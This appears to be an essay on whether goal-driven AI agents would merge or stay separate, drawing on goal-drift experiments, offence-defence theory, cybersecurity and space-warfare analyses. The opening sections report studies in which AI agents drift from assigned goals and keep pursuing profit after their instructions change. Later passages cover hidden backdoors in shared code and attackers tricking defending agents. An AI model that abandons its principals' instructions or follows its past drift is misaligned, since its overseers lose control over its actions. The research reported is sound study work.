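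When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the instructions emphasized that profit was the only goal, most of the drift disappeared. In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step toward cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely strayed after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to fail by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

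Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents usually drifted much less, so length alone wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own past replies with random text, the agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their apparent past behavior. The researchers called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

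The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested mostly resisted the same kind of pressure, but past behavior could still mislead some of them. In one test, an agent pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

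The setting also mattered. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which agents had to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from one that had strayed from the assigned goal returned to it, although several had failed to do so in the investment fund. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

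These experiments are weak evidence of how often C's goal would change. The agents got their goals from written instructions, whereas C would have its goal built in. Each test offered a choice between two goals and lasted no more than about 100 rounds, and none of the agents had the backups, resets or supervisors that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve a goal.

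The finding that an agent can pick up drift from another's records applies to the plan to consult fresh copies of a stored mind, because a fresh copy would have to learn about the case from records. If the subagents that wrote them had already strayed, their account could mislead every copy that read it, even if C briefed each copy separately. C would need records from sources unlikely to have strayed in the same direction.

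### A split or a change of goals

Drift brings back plurality only if it divides C. Suppose C's central judges gradually come to value rice at half what the founders agreed, and every subagent follows them. B's goal has lost much of its share, but there is still only one agent. If the judges on Mars change their valuation while the judges on Earth don't, and Mars can defend itself, there are two agents with different goals.

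Whether C changes as a whole or splits depends partly on how it interprets its goal. Suppose C has ten regions, and each interpreter independently has a 1% chance of drifting in any century. If all the regions follow one interpreter, there is a 1% chance that the whole system changes together. If each has its own, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one region drifts, which would usually cause a split. In both cases, an average of 1% of C's resources would stop serving the founders' goals each century.

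Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central interpretation of the system's goal where distance allows it, because parts that kept their own versions might come into conflict. They would have several sources settle any disagreement before the rest of the system acted. Regions close enough to consult one another could also outvote and repair one that had strayed, unless most of them shared the mistake. So on Earth, drift that survived these checks would be more likely to change the whole system than to split it. A split is more likely between stars, where a reply takes years.

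An overgrown system that decays might break up, as some empires did, or it might carry on badly for a very long time because no rival could replace it. The research on ancient states can't show which outcome is more common, because it counts both collapses and changes of government that left a state whole as endings.

Even a split might not last. The two parts would have the same reasons to merge that A and B had, and perhaps better tools for it, though they would know that one merger had already failed.

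Both kinds of drift give founders a reason to hesitate. Suppose, as before, that a successful merger is worth 50 to A and a treaty 45, and that A gets nothing if C's goal drifts. A merges only if it thinks the chance of drift is below 10%. But A's own goal could also drift if it stayed separate. If there is a 5% chance of that, the treaty's expected value falls to 42.75, and A would merge if it thought the chance of C's goal drifting was below 14.5%.

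Drift therefore counts against merging only to the extent that C is more likely to drift than A. C could be more likely to drift because its mixed goal may be harder to specify than A's, or less likely because it has more resources for backups and tests.

Slow drift would hardly matter to an impatient founder. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, A would value a gain 200 years away at less than one ten-thousandth of the same gain today. But founders that impatient would also care little about centuries of savings on treaties. Patient founders have the strongest reason to merge, and they also have the most to fear from a goal that changes slowly.

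## How much agents gain by merging when defence is cheap or costly

Founders might accept some risk of cheating and drift if a merger saved them enough. Much of the possible saving is what rivals spend guarding against each other, which depends on the offence–defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines this balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence is cheap.

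### What a merger adds to a treaty

Suppose two agents, A and B, produce 100 units a year between them. If attack is easy, they might spend 30 of those units guarding against each other. Merging would free up to 30, though perhaps less, because the merged agent would still have to guard against outsiders. If defence is easy, they might spend only 2 units, so merging would free at most 2. Suppose also that merging uses up resources once, equal to 5 units a year when spread over the following years. A and B would then gain up to 25 units a year by merging in the first case and lose at least 3 in the second.

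But A and B could also sign a treaty. Suppose they limit their weapons and admit each other's inspectors, which cuts the resources spent on guarding from 30 units to 10, inspections included. A merger would then save only the remaining 10 units, or 5 after subtracting the 5 that merging uses up. If a better treaty cut guarding to 4 units, A and B would do better to stay separate, even though attack would be as easy as before.

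Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could make such treaties easier to negotiate and monitor. A kind of hostage could also help. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes each side depositing a large sum of money, which it loses if it breaks a peace treaty.

The Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert judges but isn't, illustrates his worry that one party could hide a weakness in shared software. In 2015 the task was to write a program for inspectors who check whether an object is a nuclear weapon. The winning program would pass an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does, but rivals who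 rely on software to check a treaty may still need some defences of their own.

### When peace costs more than war

Agents are also more tempted to strike first when attacking takes few resources. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the fighting permanently cuts what they can produce together from 100 units a year to 80. The winner keeps all 80 because it has no rival left to guard against, so war is worth an average of 40 units a year to each side.

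| Spent on guarding | Each agent's income at peace | Average income from war | Income from a merger that costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 49 | 40 | 47.5 |

When guarding takes 30, both sides expect to do better by fighting than by living in an armed peace. Merging would be better still, but they would have to get through the handover, when power can shift. The treaty that cuts guarding to 10 removes the reason for war and most of the reason for merging.

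Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, analyze a fuller version of this choice. In their model, two equal states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. While peace lasts, the easier it is to attack, the more each state must arm to deter the other. Once attack becomes very easy, war is the only outcome, and any further advantage to the attacker reduces arms spending, because being the attacker then matters more than having a slightly larger army. Arms are most useful, and states at war spend the most on them, when neither attack nor defence has the edge.

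Cheaper attack may not always make a merger more likely. Merging may save both sides a lot, but one may conquer the other before they can agree on terms. Bressler and colleagues point out that joining voluntarily would spare both sides the war, but commitment problems and nationalist preferences often prevent it. They give Japan as an example of unification by force. From about 1467 it broke up into hundreds of independent states, and for more than a century nobody could conquer and hold much territory. Then Toyotomi Hideyoshi used siege cannons to capture castles quickly, and by 1600 Japan was a single state under Tokugawa Ieyasu.

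An easy attack may still not be worthwhile. If a war between A and B destroyed 60 of their 100 units, the winner would keep 40. With a 50% chance of winning, each side could expect only 20, which is worse than even the most heavily armed peace in the table. Bressler and colleagues think that nuclear weapons may put many countries in this position. The same could be true of AIs able to wreck each other's data centers. They would need weapons that could survive a first strike, but perhaps little else, so a merger would save them little. The model leaves out accidental war and the danger that one side attacks before the other has built its deterrent.

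### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that growth in investment can first help attackers and then help defenders. A ratio such as 3 to 1 does not capture this, because it suggests that nothing changes if both sides double their spending.

One of their models concerns software flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose a system has 100 of them. Attacker and defender each search at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have this many left to use:

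A × (100 − D) / 100

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so the attacker has few left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first phase "gap exploitation" and the second "defensive saturation."

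The same thing happens in their model of a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has two divisions, the defender puts 0.2 of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, the defender can put half a division at each point, and nothing gets through.

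For A and B, complete coverage takes a fixed amount of resources. Five divisions would take half the resources of an agent that could field ten, but only 0.5% of the resources of an agent that could field 1,000. As A and B grew richer, they could therefore spend a shrinking share of their income on guarding, and a merger would save a shrinking share. This holds only if what they have to protect grows more slowly than their wealth. An agent that keeps acquiring land and writing software also creates new gaps to guard.

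Some kinds of attack never reach saturation. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of the interceptors work, one missile in ten gets through. Scaling up from 10 missiles and 10 interceptors to 1,000 of each raises the number of missiles that get through from 1 to 100. The ship can't build a wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers in turn, but they call this far from certain.

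Their simple models each cover a single round of conflict. The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If A and B used similar AI tools, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

### What AI is doing to attack and defence

The evidence on hacking is mixed. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held for AI systems. One system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The update calls the future balance between attack and defence unclear. An attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender missed, but an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice each one.

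The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reached no firmer conclusion. According to the report, the balance between attack and defence depends partly on who gets access to the models, how much funding research gets, and what standards people set for deploying them. For example, defenders in critical industries hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to show that the tools are reliable, while attackers can use them without waiting for one.

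Other recent work suggests that attackers have the advantage. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites two studies suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. Current defences look for flaws in advance but are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes research on attackers who hide new flaws in the patches they submit to a software project. The research found that attacking this way costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated defences detect only around 62% of attempts. Defensive AI might restore the balance in the long run, though attackers can trick the defending agents.

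That ratio applies to one method, and it counts the hours of human experts who review the patches. AIs could review each other's patches for much less. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests where each side attacked and defended. When defenders had to keep intruders out and their services running, success rates for defending and breaking in did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against the idea that attackers must win, though it doesn't prove that defence is as easy as attack.

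Biological attack is harder to assess. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their question about coverage still applies. A germ can't infect a computer, so it threatens an AI mainly through the people, animals or crops that the AI depends on or cares about. A plant disease could ruin B's whole goal. B could cover every route of infection if it grew rice in sealed buildings, but probably not if it grew rice in open fields across a continent. One way to limit such attacks today is to let only vetted organizations use the most sensitive tools. Rival AIs that could develop those tools themselves would need another defence.

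Whether physical attack has the advantage over defence depends a lot on where the fighting happens. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whichever side seizes the initiative, so even defenders there must counterattack at once. Kleitz doesn't think this makes war inevitable, because states can still rely on deterrence and arms control.

Scholars also disagree about how much the offence-defence balance explains. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any meaningful balance substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are. Leaders have often misjudged the balance. Bressler and colleagues list invasions whose planners expected quick victories but faced years of attrition, including Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980.

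The balance between attack and defence also reverses. In 1915 every offensive on the Western Front failed and gained very little ground, but by 1918 tanks and new tactics had made attack much more practical. Siege cannons made medieval walls obsolete in the fifteenth century, until architects designed fortifications that could withstand them. A merger is much harder to undo. If A and B merge because attack is easy this decade, they may have given up their independence to avoid a defence burden that would have fallen anyway. That gives them some reason to sign a treaty and wait, unless they expect one of them to strike in the meantime.

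### Conflict between stars and galaxies

Distance may favour defence much more strongly. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the researcher Beren Millidge imagined a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. He concluded that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and that the war would last millions of years or longer and use more resources than the conquered galaxy was worth.

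One reason, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), is that an invasion ship has to slow down when it arrives. Equipment at home can help launch the ship, but the ship must carry its own fuel for braking. If it travels at three times the speed of its exhaust, it must begin braking with a total mass of about 20 tonnes for every tonne that arrives (e³ ≈ 20), even before allowing for relativity.

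Millidge made exceptions for an attacker driven by ideology, a defender taken by surprise, and a young civilization that hasn't yet built its defences. He also warned that he isn't a physicist. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned critique, lists nine objections and rates three as major. One is that laser beams spread out. By a rough calculation, infrared light from a source one kilometer wide would be spread over 24 billion kilometers by the time it reached Andromeda, about 160 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Light from a far larger source would spread less. But this objection mainly weakens a weapon Millidge gave the attacker, so it doesn't overturn his conclusion.

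Gwern.net's *Colder Wars* argues the opposite, that the threat of mutual destruction will fail to deter attacks in space and preemptive strikes are close to certain. If so, distant civilizations would have much to fear from each other. They would also find it very hard to merge, since a single round of messages between galaxies would take millions of years.

Easy defence in space protects whatever separation exists when the agents leave Earth. If A and B settle different galaxies, neither has much to gain from conquering the other or merging with it. If they merged into C before leaving Earth, C would settle both galaxies. Plurality could then return only if some of C's distant subagents broke away, and C would struggle to bring them back because they could defend themselves easily.

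### Why merging may stop at a few blocs

When there are many agents, they also have to choose how far to merge. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explained the size of countries by a trade-off. Larger countries can share the cost of things like defence among more people, but their citizens want more varied things from a single government. Agents could face the same trade-off, with each successive merger saving less and bringing together more diverse goals.

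Suppose 16 agents are arranged in a row so that neighbors have the most similar goals. Each pair of separate blocs spends 0.25 units a year guarding against each other. Neighbors merge into blocs of equal size, and each bloc settles shared questions by taking the position in its middle. Each founding agent then loses 0.1 units a year for every step between its own position and the middle.

| Number of blocs | Cost of guarding | Cost of compromise | Total |
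|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The first round of mergers saves 23 units on guarding, while the last saves only 0.25 and adds 3.2 to the losses from compromise. The total of guarding and compromise losses is lowest with four blocs. Founders at the two ends of the row would lose far more than those in the middle if everyone merged into a single agent, so they would be the first to refuse.

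The result depends on two assumptions. Merged agents lose from compromise only on choices that they all have to share. A country has one set of laws, but C can grow rice in one place and build telescopes in another, so AIs might merge further than countries do. The table also assumes that guarding depends on the number of rivals, but the United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on arms when they were the only two superpowers. If guarding instead takes 10 units in total for as long as any rival remains, the total for guarding and compromise is 10 with 16 separate agents, 10.8 with eight blocs, 13.2 with two, and 6.4 with one. Partial mergers then increase the total, and only a merger of all 16 agents reduces it, which they would have to arrange at once.

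Geography can also limit how far merging goes. Bressler and colleagues argue that people gain from political unity in areas where attack is easy inside the borders and hard across them. Their examples include islands such as Great Britain and regions enclosed by mountains and sea, such as Italy. They don't extend this to the whole world, because projecting power across oceans and mountain ranges is difficult. Their claim is about what would be good for people, but it also suggests where AIs would gain the most from merging. Blocs might form around a planet, or around a network whose parts can easily attack each other.

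Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *Balance of power* (2025) that natural limits to scale are weakening. If so, merging could go further than past experience suggests. In the first version of the example, cutting the losses from compromise by three quarters would lower the best number of blocs from four to two, but they would have to fall by about 92% before a single agent did best. Weaker limits to scale therefore favour fewer, larger blocs, but they lead to a singleton only if the limits almost disappear or the last two rivals still spend a lot on guarding.

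### Merging to survive a stronger rival

A powerful neighbour can make a merger worthwhile even if merging saves nothing on defence. Suppose a bloc with 50 units faces two agents with 25 each, and each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its resources. The bloc would beat either agent with a probability of 0.8 (2,500 against 625). If a war uses up 5 of its units and the winner takes everything, attacking one agent would leave it with an expected 0.8 × 75 − 5 = 55 units, more than the 50 it already has, so it attacks.

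If the two agents merge first, the bloc faces an equal. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, so the bloc does better to leave them alone. An agent that stayed separate and expected an attack could count on only 0.2 × 75 = 15 units, even ignoring its own losses from the war. It would therefore accept any merger that left it with more than 15, even a wasteful one with a partner whose goals were quite different.

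An alliance would deter the bloc as well as a merger if both agents were sure to keep it. But once the bloc attacks one ally, the other may prefer to stay out of the war, and the bloc may count on that. After a merger, neither could stay out. The same fear was part of the argument for uniting the American states. In the *Federalist Papers*, as Bressler and colleagues recount, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay warned that separate states would fight one another and need expensive standing armies. The states federated but kept their own governments.

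In the example, the pressure to merge stops when two equal blocs remain, because neither gains by attacking and there is no stronger rival to unite against. The pressure would return if one bloc began to outgrow the other, but the weaker bloc would have no third party to join.

### What could bring competition to an end

Assadi asks the related question of what could stop competition from deciding the future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land.

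He names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree to avoid them. Or a strong defensive advantage could let each group safely ignore its competitors. Distance gave the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands this kind of protection until ships could reach them.

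If competition continues whenever all three conditions are absent, we can calculate a minimum probability for it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that strong coordination then fails too, and an 80% chance that defence then has no strong advantage. Leaving aside extinction, the chance of continued competition is at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for particular ones. He argues that a person has to be very confident in at least one of the conditions to dismiss continued competition.

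Of the three conditions that would end uncontrolled competition, only a world government would also end separation. Under the other two, many agents would remain, and they would either keep their agreements or be too well defended to need them. In the example, the chance that separate powers last is therefore closer to 60% than to 34%.

A world government could come from agreement, or from one power pulling ahead. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country that has 15% today to 95%. A conqueror would need a larger lead if defence took few resources. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it aims at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would. But if only one country had a reliable shield against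 nuclear missiles, it might conquer the rest without being much richer.

Like Bostrom, Assadi sees the long growth of political units as a reason to expect a single world authority eventually. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a government that did would also have to last. If it broke up into competing states after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.
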